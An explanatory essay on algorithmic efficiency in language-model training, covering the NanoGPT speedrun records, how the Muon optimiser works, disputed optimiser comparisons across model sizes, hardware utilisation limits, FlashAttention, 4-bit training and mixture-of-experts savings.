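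The contest nearly tests progress without better hardware, because every record uses the same type of chip. But contestants could run as many experiments as they could pay for, and they benefited from new releases of outside software. Differences between machines also make the smallest gains hard to measure. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) measured 85.9 seconds on a rented machine for code with an official time of about 82 seconds. That difference is several times larger than the 0.6 seconds by which djdumpling's own entry beat the record.

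### What the contestants changed

One of the largest improvements came in November 2024, when the record fell from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. A Transformer's attention layers compare each token with earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation over long passages. A contestant switched to FlexAttention, a new tool in the PyTorch software library that can restrict those comparisons efficiently. By autumn 2025, the record code started each run with attention windows of 128 tokens in most layers and 384 in the others, then lengthened them in stages to 768 and 2,560.

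Another change altered how the code divides text into batches. According to one contestant's account, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, some FineWeb documents contain up to 70,000 tokens, while each training step used 262,144. A single document could therefore fill a quarter of a step and have too much influence on that step's update. The new code gives each chip the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 documents, so every step draws on at least 128 documents. The model also no longer has to learn from passages that start in the middle of a document. The change saved about 3 seconds. The tables that turn tokens into vectors and back are also now updated only on every second step, which halved the data the chips had to exchange for those tables and saved another 4 seconds.

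The change behind djdumpling's record in May 2026 was much smaller. For each token, attention produces a vector y, which is a weighted mix of vectors from that token and earlier ones. Part of y points in the same direction as the token's own vector, and the network already carries that information forward by another route. The new step removes some of it:

y_new = y − g · (y · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is the token's own vector scaled to length 1, and g sets how much to remove. With g fixed at 1 in three layers, the model narrowly missed the target loss. djdumpling and two classmates then applied the removal in six layers and let the model learn a separate g, starting from zero, for each part of each attention layer. The loss improved enough for them to cut training from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410.

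METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. These factors multiply to roughly the whole 31-fold gain to March 2026. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but inventions made up a third of the later ones. Much of the total gain therefore came from bringing an old baseline up to current practice, which a company at the frontier would already have done.

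### How fast the contest progressed

The first 15-fold improvement took eight months. In February 2025 Jordan tightened the timing rules and re-timed the record at 2.997 minutes. By June 2026 the record had fallen by a further factor of about 2.3, or roughly 1.8 per year. This slower rate is probably a better guide than the early months to what skilled people can find once they have used up the obvious improvements, at least on a model this small.

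METR also cites two analyses of training efficiency since GPT-2, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach. Both find that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. This looks low for a contest in which training became 31 times faster in under two years. The reason is that Gundlach treats the contest as a stand-in for progress since 2019 and spreads a gain of roughly 30-fold over seven years:

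30^(1/7) ≈ 1.63

Gundlach attributes nearly all of the contest's gain to fewer operations, with faster code adding a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole period. Jordan's token counts are consistent with this. The baseline trained on 10 billion tokens, while the first version to take less than three minutes needed about 0.73 billion, so the amount of text fell 14-fold and the time fell 15-fold. But Karpathy's baseline already had highly optimised code, so faster code could contribute less than in 2019. Over the longer period, Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, including faster code, while Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75-fold. They agree on operations but not on how much engineers saved by running each operation faster.

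Gundlach's rate for the contest is close to the factor of 1.58 a year from his earlier experiments for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The match is partly luck, because over 2019 to 2023, the only years both cover, the total gain is 2.85-fold in the experiments and 6.77-fold at the contest's rate. Gundlach suspects that some of the contest's savings don't carry over to larger models and that contestants fitted their methods too closely to this one task, though his experiments may also have missed some real improvements.

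### How Muon works

The optimiser Muon is the contest's best-known invention and has the most evidence from larger models. AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts each parameter separately, according to the recent size of its gradients, whereas Muon treats each weight matrix in the network's inner layers as a whole.

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. If a few of an update's singular values are much larger than the rest, the update changes the weights almost entirely in the corresponding directions. Lingle explains in *AdamW or Muon?* that Muon replaces the update with the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, so the new update is equally large in every direction.

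Each step works as follows:

1. Muon adds the latest gradient to a running average of earlier ones. This average is the momentum matrix.
2. It divides the matrix by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1.
3. It applies a formula called a Newton–Schulz iteration five times, which brings the singular values close together.
4. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights.

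Calculating the singular values exactly would have made Muon too slow to be useful, according to Jordan. The Newton–Schulz iteration needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly:

X_new = 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

To see why it works, write X as USVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S holds the singular values. Then (XXᵀ)X equals US³Vᵀ, and the last term contains S⁵ in the same way. The directions stay the same, and each singular value x becomes

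f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

| Starting value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

Values that started a hundredfold apart end up almost equal, though they fluctuate between about 0.68 and 1.13 instead of settling at exactly 1. Jordan and his collaborators accepted this in exchange for speed. The formula raises small values quickly, multiplying those near zero by about 3.4 in each round, and the remaining variation made little difference to training. A more accurate formula later saved about one second. varunneal describes another refinement in the record code, NorMuon, which also adjusts parts of the update according to how much they have recently varied, somewhat as Adam does for single parameters.

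The extra work is small when batches are large. For a square matrix of width n, five rounds take about 30n³ operations. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B, so Muon adds roughly 5n/B to the work. With a width of 768 and a batch of 262,144 tokens, this is 1.5%, in line with Jordan's report of less than 2% extra time. With a batch of 8,192 tokens, it would be 47%. Jordan also found that Muon used less memory than Adam and needed about two-thirds as much text to reach the target.

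### Savings from retuning alone

A newer track of the speedrun focuses on optimisers and counts training steps instead of seconds. *Leaderboard*, a list of its early results, gives 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,600 for Muon in April 2026. Raising Muon's learning rate from 0.02 to 0.025 and its weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) from 0.01 to 0.0125 cut its count to 3,500. By August the tuned version of Muon needed 3,250 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which used this track to test AI agents.

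Better settings therefore cut the steps by almost 10% without any new method. They also raised Muon's measured advantage over the original AdamW entry from 1.56-fold to 1.73-fold. A contestant who compared a new optimiser with the first Muon entry could have claimed up to a 1.1-fold improvement that was due to the baseline's poor settings. The latest claim on this track, not yet accepted in August, was 2,600 steps. It came from better optimisers and schedules, but Prime Intellect says it is not strongly convinced that such methods would work in real model training.

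### Trying the changes on larger models

The three-minute version of the speedrun takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, and the largest commercial runs use around 200 million times as much compute. Public tests of the speedrun's changes cover only the low end of the range between the two.

A second track starts from GPT-2 Medium, which has 350 million parameters, and sets a target loss of 2.92. Contestants copied most of their improvements on this track from the small one, all at once. According to Gundlach, the gains on the two tracks were very similar, though slightly larger on the small one. The similarity is encouraging, but the medium model is less than three times as big as the small one.

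In October 2024, Jordan tried a larger jump in size, using that month's code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the GPT-2 of the same size on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. On the small model, the same code was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's, so the saving fell from about 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold. The exact difference may not mean much, because the small-model contest measures loss and this comparison used a benchmark. Still, a large part of the early gain survived a twelvefold increase in model size without new techniques.

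Companies have used Muon to train much larger models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and METR lists GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, as also using Muon. This is strong evidence that Muon works at the frontier, but much weaker evidence of how much it saves, because companies rarely train a model that size twice to compare optimisers.

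Moonshot did publish a comparison on smaller models in 2025. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Moonshot claimed that Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW for models with several billion parameters, if developers added weight decay and matched the size of the updates. Matching the updates matters because each row of an n-by-n orthogonal matrix has length 1, so its entries are typically about 1/√n in size. In a matrix 16 times as wide, each weight would move a quarter as far unless the developer corrected for width. Settings that work on a small model can therefore make Muon look worse on a large one.

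### Speed-ups that shrink with model size

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tested claims like Moonshot's. They compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on between 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla ratio) and eight times that.

Many earlier papers comparing optimisers copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, including a learning rate that was too low for small models. Changing only that learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Several claimed speed-ups of 2x for other optimisers came from comparisons with this weak baseline.

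To avoid repeating the mistake, the researchers tuned each optimiser separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time while holding the others fixed, kept the new value if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. Doing this for every setting on larger models would have taken too much compute. They therefore identified the few hyperparameters whose best values depend on scale, tuned those for models up to 520 million parameters, and fitted a formula to predict the best values for a model with 1.2 billion.

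They then worked out how much text AdamW would need to match each optimiser's final loss. The speed-up is

speed-up = D_AdamW / D_new

where D is the number of training tokens. No optimiser beat the tuned AdamW by more than about 1.4x. The best ones, including Muon and a slower optimiser called SOAP, all work with whole matrices. They gave about 1.3x for models up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. By then NAdamW, a simple variant of AdamW that looks slightly ahead when it averages gradients, did about as well as Muon.

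The 1.1x saving didn't produce higher benchmark scores either. The 1.2-billion-parameter model, trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, averaged 67.15% across ten tests with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon. Wen and colleagues predicted from the trend in the losses that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio.

They criticise Moonshot's comparison for using the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimisers, testing only one ratio of text to parameters, and comparing models before training had finished. The last point matters because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and an optimiser that leads halfway through may fall behind when they do.

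But the evidence for the decline is weak at the largest size. The researchers checked their hyperparameter formula at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search for AdamW, and the settings it predicted gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They didn't report such a check for Muon. A 1.1x saving in text on their longest 1.2-billion-parameter runs corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.005 under the corrected Chinchilla formula, so a small error in Muon's settings could have hidden much of its advantage.

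*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) contradicts Wen and colleagues. It argues that optimisers like Muon give consistent gains across model sizes if researchers transfer hyperparameters properly. muP addresses the same transfer problem for AdamW.

### New comparisons in 2026

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the optimisers in much larger runs, on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. After matching the typical size of the optimisers' updates, it finds that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. This counts against the simple extrapolation that Muon's advantage disappears a little above 1.2 billion parameters.

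It doesn't necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues, whose forecast for 7 billion parameters assumed the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. A trillion tokens is more than seven times what that ratio implies for a model of that size, and they also found that the advantage of matrix-based optimisers grows with the amount of training text. So the saving may shrink with model size but grow with the length of training. Most commercial models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the results for long runs are probably more relevant to them.

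The larger study also found that AdamW's results got worse with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while SOAP and Muon remained stable. Stability with large batches helps a company that wants to spread a run over more chips and finish sooner. A company with a fixed stock of chips would gain less, because it could use smaller batches instead.

*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), which proposes a cheaper version of SOAP, gives the final losses for three smaller models.

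| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.305 |
| 350 million | 3.040 | 2.998 | 2.983 |
| 760 million | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.791 |

Muon's lead over AdamW in loss shrinks from 0.057 to 0.042 between the first two sizes, but hardly changes after that. Since loss falls more slowly as models grow, the same lead can mean a larger factor of compute saved on a bigger model. These losses therefore don't show a steady decline in efficiency gain.

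The results are less favourable when measured in time. Each step took about 15% longer with Muon than with AdamW, and at the largest size SOAP's steps took 2.3 times as long as AdamW's. As a result, Muon reached AdamW's final loss only 3% to 4% sooner on the two smaller models and about 5% later on the largest. A Muon run planned to stop at that loss would have lowered its learning rate earlier and probably got there faster, so these times may understate Muon's advantage. Still, on a fixed set of chips, training on fewer tokens doesn't help if the optimiser's extra calculations take up the time saved.

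*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports an even larger gap between savings in tokens and savings in time. It trains two language models and two image classifiers, starting each pair of runs from the same random weights. Muon won every main comparison at equal amounts of data. At equal training time, it still won for images, but AdamW won for language. The standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time, whereas Muon added less than 2% in Jordan's optimised runs. These were small models on one chip, so we can't infer which optimiser is faster on a large cluster. But the results do show that part of Muon's saving depends on how efficiently it is implemented.

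### Why fair tuning decides the answer

Poor settings can distort a comparison in either direction. Let W be the factor by which they raise the compute a method needs. Then

measured gain = true gain × W_old / W_new

If a new optimiser has a true gain of 1.1 and the old one wastes half its compute because of a bad learning rate, the measured gain is 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. Wen and colleagues found roughly this error in comparisons based on the GPT-3 settings.

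By the same formula, the measured gain can shrink on larger models even when the true gain doesn't. Suppose the true gain is 1.4 at every size and researchers tune both methods perfectly on a small model. If the old method's settings carry over to a larger model but the new method's don't, and W_new rises to 1.27 as a result, the measured gain falls to 1.1. Researchers might then reject a useful method for not scaling, when the only problem was its settings. This is the main disagreement between Wen and colleagues and the paper on hyperparameter transfer.

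Giving both methods the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because each may work best with different ones. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and about 0.1 for AdamW, although the two are conceptually similar. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, AdamW's best learning rate was well above Muon's, so the researchers searched a separate range for each.

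Which method is better in practice also depends on how much tuning a developer can do. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* estimates how each method would do if a developer could try only one setting, chosen at random from a fixed list. On a measure of loss over the whole run, Muon would do 13.7% worse than with its best setting, and AdamW would do 7.5% worse than with its own. So even when Muon does better with the best settings, it can be the riskier choice for a run too expensive to repeat. If hardware stopped improving, developers would have more time to learn the right settings for a given scale, because the scale would stop changing every year.

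### Which changes carry over

Researchers knew about the transfer problem well before Muon. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, the 2021 comparison that found a benefit from gated layers, reimplemented many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly simple changes or had originated in that codebase. The researchers deliberately kept the hyperparameters fixed, so they may have rejected some changes that needed different settings. But a developer who adopts a published change without retuning faces the same conditions.

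The speedrun savings most likely to hold on large models are those that contestants borrowed from larger models, such as rotary position signals. These had already worked at a larger scale, so a frontier developer gains nothing from them. Muon is the clearest case of a saving that went from small models to large ones. Its basic step applies to a weight matrix of any size, but the update needs rescaling, and the size of the saving is still disputed.

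Exact settings are the least likely to carry over to larger models. A learning rate, batch size or schedule of window lengths that saves two seconds on a model with 124 million parameters will usually need replacing. Jordan also doubts that methods imposing extra structure on the network will scale. He gives the example of logit softcapping, which limits how high the network can score any possible next token. But the contestants took that idea from Gemma 2, a family of much larger Google models, so even an expert's guess about what will scale needs testing.

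Small, short tests can miss savings as well as exaggerate them, because short runs favour some methods over others. The three-minute version of the speedrun trains on only about 6 tokens per parameter, less than a third of the Chinchilla ratio, and the record in May 2026 took about 1,450 steps. djdumpling's team tried several published optimisers that keep a very slow average of past gradients or weights, but all of them failed. One of these, AdEMAMix, averages over tens of thousands of steps, so the run ends long before it can help. In longer runs on a model with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix was one of the two best of 11 optimisers. Wen and colleagues also found that SOAP overtook Muon when models trained on more text.

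Tuning has also made the contest's existing components hard to replace. djdumpling's team tried a couple of dozen ideas, and most made training worse. When they made the scaling of attention scores learnable, every value returned to about 1.0 within 200 steps, which suggests that the existing scaling was already close to the best. The idea that worked added something new instead of replacing a tuned part. djdumpling explains that an addition only has to help, while a replacement has to beat a component that skilled people have spent months adjusting.

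## How much faster existing chips could train

A new optimiser changes how a model learns, so its benefit may shrink on a larger model. The benefit of faster code is less likely to shrink, because the code does the same calculation in less time. But no program can run a chip faster than its peak speed, so the possible saving depends on how close to that speed training already runs.

An example from ordinary computing makes the possible speedup on existing chips look very large. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that once transistors stop shrinking, the most promising gains will come from software, algorithms and chip architecture. They start with a four-line Python program that multiplies two matrices. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster, and tuning it for the processor brought the total speedup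 to 62,806 times. Schardl's *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023) gives slightly different figures for a version from an MIT course.

| Version | Running time | Share of the machine's peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | 0.0008% |
| C | 1,156 s | 0.014% |
| Reordered loops and compiler optimisation | 54.6 s | 0.3% |
| Work spread over all processor cores | 3.04 s | 5.4% |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 s | 12.6% |
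| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.39 s | 41.7% |

The Python program could improve so much because it left almost the whole machine idle. The last version could speed up by a factor of 2.4 at most. Training code starts near the bottom of this table, among the fastest versions. Developers write much of it in Python, but the Python only selects which operations the chip runs, and the matrix multiplications run in libraries that specialists have already tuned. In Schardl's example, Intel's ready-made library reached 40.1% of peak speed without any work by the user.

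### How close training comes to peak speed

The usual measure of utilisation is

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the operations per token as 6N + 12 · layers · width · s, where N is the number of parameters and s is the length of the passage in tokens. The second term counts the operations used to compare tokens with one another. In a standard Transformer, N is about 12 · layers · width², so the second term is about s/(6 · width) times the first. With a width of 8,192, the second term adds 17% to the first for passages of 8,192 tokens, but is 2.7 times as large as the first for passages of 131,072 tokens.

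Utilisation counts only the operations that the model needs, so if developers save memory by calculating some intermediate results twice, the second calculation is excluded. Monitoring software often displays a different figure, called GPU utilisation, which can stay high while the chip waits for data, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out.

Published figures vary widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for a run on 128 H100 chips, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300. The other figures below deserve some caution because they come from the largely AI-written comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that listed innovations missing from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

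| Run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | About 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | About 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | About 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4, 2025 | About 32,000 H100 | 39% of the 16-bit peak |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 2025 | 128 H100 | 56% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | B300 | 21% of the 16-bit peak |

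Even a perfectly organised run wouldn't reach 100% of a chip's advertised peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* cites a best achievable speed for matrix multiplication on an H100 of 794.5 trillion operations per second, which is 80% of the advertised 989 trillion. The ceiling used below is 80%, though this is a practical figure for one chip, not a physical limit. Another commenter on Byrnes's post puts the equivalent at about 60% for GPUs and 95% for Google's TPUs. A whole training run also includes slower steps than matrix multiplication, so its real ceiling is somewhat lower.

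Beam's 21% is about 470 trillion useful operations per second on each chip. The older H100s in the *Deep Ignorance* run reached 558 trillion each, although their peak speed is less than half that of Beam's B300s. The two runs differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a faster chip doesn't guarantee faster training. Restarts slowed Beam further because the chips needed a warm-up after each one, which lowered the average over all training steps to 18%.

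### Waiting for memory and for other chips

ENCCS, a Swedish centre that teaches supercomputing, explains the roofline model, which sets two limits on a program's speed:

speed ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

A chip roughly like the H100 can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and move 3 trillion bytes a second to or from its main memory, so it needs to do about 333 operations on each byte to stay busy. Multiplying two square matrices of width n takes 2n³ operations. In 16-bit numbers, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the chip does n/3 operations per byte. For a width of 4,096 that is 1,365, well above the 333 needed. Adding the same two matrices takes only one operation for every six bytes, so the chip runs at 0.05% of its peak speed. Training involves many small steps like this between the large multiplications.

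Large runs also lose time to communication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that exchanging parameters and gradients takes 10–15% of the time on 64 GPUs. If the model is too big for one group of chips, developers can assign its layers to several groups in sequence, like stations on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first group finishes early. With p groups and a batch split into m parts, the idle share is

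(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

For four groups this is 25% with 9 parts and 15% with 17, the same range as in the guide. Applying both losses to the 80% ceiling reduces utilisation to between 51% and 61%. The best large run in the table reached 55%, so its engineers may have had little left to gain without changing how they divided the work. Careless organisation wastes far more time. According to the guide, assigning a job to random machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

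### FlashAttention

Chips used to spend most of their time on attention waiting for memory. For a passage of s tokens, each attention unit calculates an s-by-s table of scores that measure how relevant each token is to every other. It converts each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. Older code wrote the scores to main memory, read them back to calculate the weights, then wrote the weights to memory and read them back to calculate the averages.

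With 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes at 16 bits each. Moving it four times takes about 0.18 milliseconds on the example chip, while the arithmetic takes only about 0.034 milliseconds if each vector has 128 entries.

FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. The difficulty is that each weight depends on the sum over its whole row, which the program doesn't know until it has seen every block. It therefore keeps three running quantities for each token: the largest score so far, m; a sum of exponentials, ℓ; and a weighted total of value vectors, o. For a new block with scores z_j and value vectors v_j, the updates are

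m_new = max(m, largest z_j)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) · ℓ + Σ e^(z_j − m_new)

o_new = e^(m − m_new) · o + Σ e^(z_j − m_new) · v_j

Multiplying by e^(m − m_new) corrects the earlier totals whenever a larger score appears. After the last block, o/ℓ equals the ordinary result apart from rounding, and the full table never has to be stored in main memory. In the example, arithmetic becomes the limit and the minimum time falls to about a fifth.

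Byrnes reports that FlashAttention made some training setups three times faster overall and others less. A commenter thinks the factor of 3 applies to attention alone. If attention takes a share a of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole run speeds up by

1/(1 − a + a/k)

Making one third of a run's training time 3 times faster speeds up the whole run by a factor of only 1.29. Further work on attention would save little in runs like Beam's, where attention's core operations make up about 2% of the total. It matters much more for models that train on very long passages.

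### Fewer bits per number

Chips can multiply short numbers faster than long ones. Training in 16 bits was standard for years, until DeepSeek used 8 bits for much of the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes 8-bit training as widely adopted, follows DeepSeek's approach for its own 8-bit baseline, and tests whether 4 bits are enough. It lists these speeds for matrix multiplication on two of the company's chips:

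| Format | GB200, relative to 16-bit | GB300, relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2x | 2x |
| 6-bit | 2x | 2x |
| 4-bit | 4x | 6x |

Six-bit numbers are a quarter shorter than 8-bit ones, but the chips multiply both at the same rate. A shorter format speeds up arithmetic only if the chip has circuits for it. An H100 has none for 4-bit numbers, so a program has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying. Storing numbers in 4 bits still saves memory, but multiplying them takes as long as it would in the longer format. If hardware stopped improving, shortening the format would therefore speed up arithmetic only down to the shortest format that existing chips can multiply quickly.

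A 4-bit number in NVIDIA's format can have only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 16 numbers therefore shares a scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, dividing by a scale of 0.002 turns it into 6. Another number, 0.0044, becomes 2.2 and rounds to 2, which stands for 0.004. But if the block also contains an outlier of 0.12, the scale has to be 0.02, and 0.0044 becomes 0.22 and rounds to zero, as does any other number in the block smaller than 0.005.

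NVIDIA's method limits the damage in four ways:

- It mixes numbers together before rounding, which spreads outliers over many entries.
- It rounds gradients at random, so that 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, which is correct on average.
- It rounds each weight to the same value in the forward and backward passes.
- It keeps 16% of the main layers in 16 bits, mostly those near the end of the network.

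With this method, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap grew to slightly over 1.5% at the end. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% for the 4-bit model and 62.62% for the 8-bit model). The 4-bit model did worse on coding, scoring 56.67% against 59.52%, which NVIDIA suspects is due to noise in the tests.

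Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several 4-bit methods and compared the result with 16-bit training. After a trillion tokens, the loss gap was just under 1.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. When they used 4 bits for every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens, although a similar method had worked on small models in short runs. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Faster code that works in small tests is normally safe to use in large runs, but low precision is an exception because rounding changes the calculation.

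Even a 1% loss gap can offset much of the gain from faster training. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model in 16 bits would reach a loss 1.2% above its final value after about half of the trillion tokens, so 4-bit training would have to be twice as fast just to break even. This is only a rough estimate, since the formula's constants come from different text and NVIDIA's benchmark scores suggest less harm. NVIDIA also found that switching to 16 bits for the last part of training reduces the gap.

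The layers that stay in 16 bits also limit the speed. If they account for 15% of the matrix multiplication and the rest runs four times as fast, training is 1/(0.15 + 0.85/4), or about 2.8, times as fast as in 16 bits. That is only 1.4 times as fast as training entirely in 8 bits. Even these figures are calculated from peak speeds, because NVIDIA's report concentrates on accuracy rather than running time.

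### At most a few-fold, and only once

Raising utilisation from 45% to the 80% ceiling makes training about 1.8 times as fast (80/45). Halving the number of bits can at most double the speed again on most chips, so the two changes together make training at most 3.6 times as fast. On a GB300, where going from 8 to 4 bits triples the peak speed, training could be at most 5.3 times as fast.

Reaching that limit would be very hard, because faster arithmetic does little to reduce the time spent waiting. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds at 45% utilisation. The arithmetic would take 45 milliseconds at peak speed, and the other 55 are lost. Using numbers with half as many bits cuts the arithmetic to 22.5 milliseconds. If the lost time stays the same, the step takes 77.5 milliseconds and training is only 1.3 times faster. Shorter numbers also reduce some of the waiting, but to get the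 full factor of 3.6, engineers would have to cut the lost time from 55 milliseconds to less than 6.

A more realistic target is the 55% utilisation that MegaScale reached, plus the 1.4-fold gain from 4-bit numbers when some layers stay in 16 bits, which together would make training about 1.7 times as fast. Developers who start with lower utilisation have more to gain. Starting from Beam's 21%, better utilisation alone could in principle make training 3.8 times as fast.

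Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that training efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, the whole factor of 3.6 equals about 15 months of progress, and it could be gained only once on the same chips. Leiserson and colleagues didn't expect software to replace Moore's law smoothly either. Their abstract, as quoted by Mytton, describes future gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

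### Tuning for chips that no longer change

Utilisation has hardly risen since 2019, even though engineers keep finding ways to speed up training code, because they have to redo much of the work whenever the hardware changes, as in Byrnes's example of the company that buys more chips.

Schardl shows the same problem with matrix multiplication. One version of the program took 0.70 seconds on the original machine and reached 23.5% of its peak speed. On a newer machine with more than five times the peak speed, nearly the same program took 0.88 seconds and reached only 3.4% of peak. Rewriting its innermost part by hand for the new processor cut the time to 0.052 seconds and raised the speed to 57.7% of peak. The rewritten program was faster than Intel's library on all 48 cores, but slower on 24.

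On frozen hardware, this work would accumulate instead of going out of date. Byrnes guesses that engineers who keep the same machines and training setup could gain a factor of 20 over a careless first version, or perhaps 3 if they start many months later, after the easy improvements have been made. The commenter who listed the utilisation figures objected that large runs differ by less than a factor of 2. Both can be right, since companies don't start expensive runs with careless code. Byrnes's factor of 3 includes shorter number formats and is just under the limit of 3.6. Code has also contributed modestly in the public records, with a factor of about 1.1 in Gundlach's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun and 2.5 in Byrnes's rough split of nanochat's savings.

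How much engineers could speed up training by tuning their code depends on whether the total stock of chips also stops growing. If companies kept buying chips, clusters would keep growing and engineers would still have to deal with new communication losses. If the stock stopped growing, they could spend several years refining the code for one cluster. They could also split the cluster between two training runs, each using half the chips for twice as long, which would reduce the losses from connecting so many chips. Each run would take longer to finish, but a developer who no longer expected better chips next year would have less reason to hurry.

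### Using only part of the model

Mixture of experts saves compute in a different way, by skipping most of the model's parameters for each token. Some layers contain many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, selects a few and combines their outputs:

output = Σ g_i · E_i(x)

Here x is the vector for the token, E_i(x) is the output of a selected expert and g_i is the weight the router gives that expert. Agrusa and colleagues' 4-bit experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model with 128 experts in each of these layers. The router sends each token to six of them, and every token also passes through two shared experts, so about 3 billion parameters are active for each token. Training takes roughly 18 billion operations per token, a tenth of what a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need.

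The efficiency gain is less than tenfold, because a dense model with 30 billion parameters would usually predict text better. The fair comparison is with the dense model that reaches the same loss using the least training compute. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40% compute saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, a gain of 1.7, which is close to the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. But *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its parameters.

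That 7 comes from a fitted formula rather than from a pair of runs at 10²² FLOP. The researchers tested the formula by fitting it only to models with gains below 6, and it predicted the larger gains well. The estimates also differ partly because the models activate different shares of their parameters, and activating a smaller share is the main source of the higher gain. It is unclear how far the gain would keep growing with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) distinguishes cases where extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents, so loss falls no faster with compute than before.

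A mixture-of-experts model needs more memory because the chips have to store every expert, even though each token uses only a few. In NVIDIA's 4-bit method, the main copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's records all stay in 32 bits. With AdamW, these take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 480 gigabytes for 30 billion parameters. If the model performed as well as a dense one with 9 billion parameters trained on the same text, it would save two-thirds of the compute but need more than three times the memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the mixture-of-experts model would need at least six chips and the dense one at least two, before counting the memory for intermediate results.

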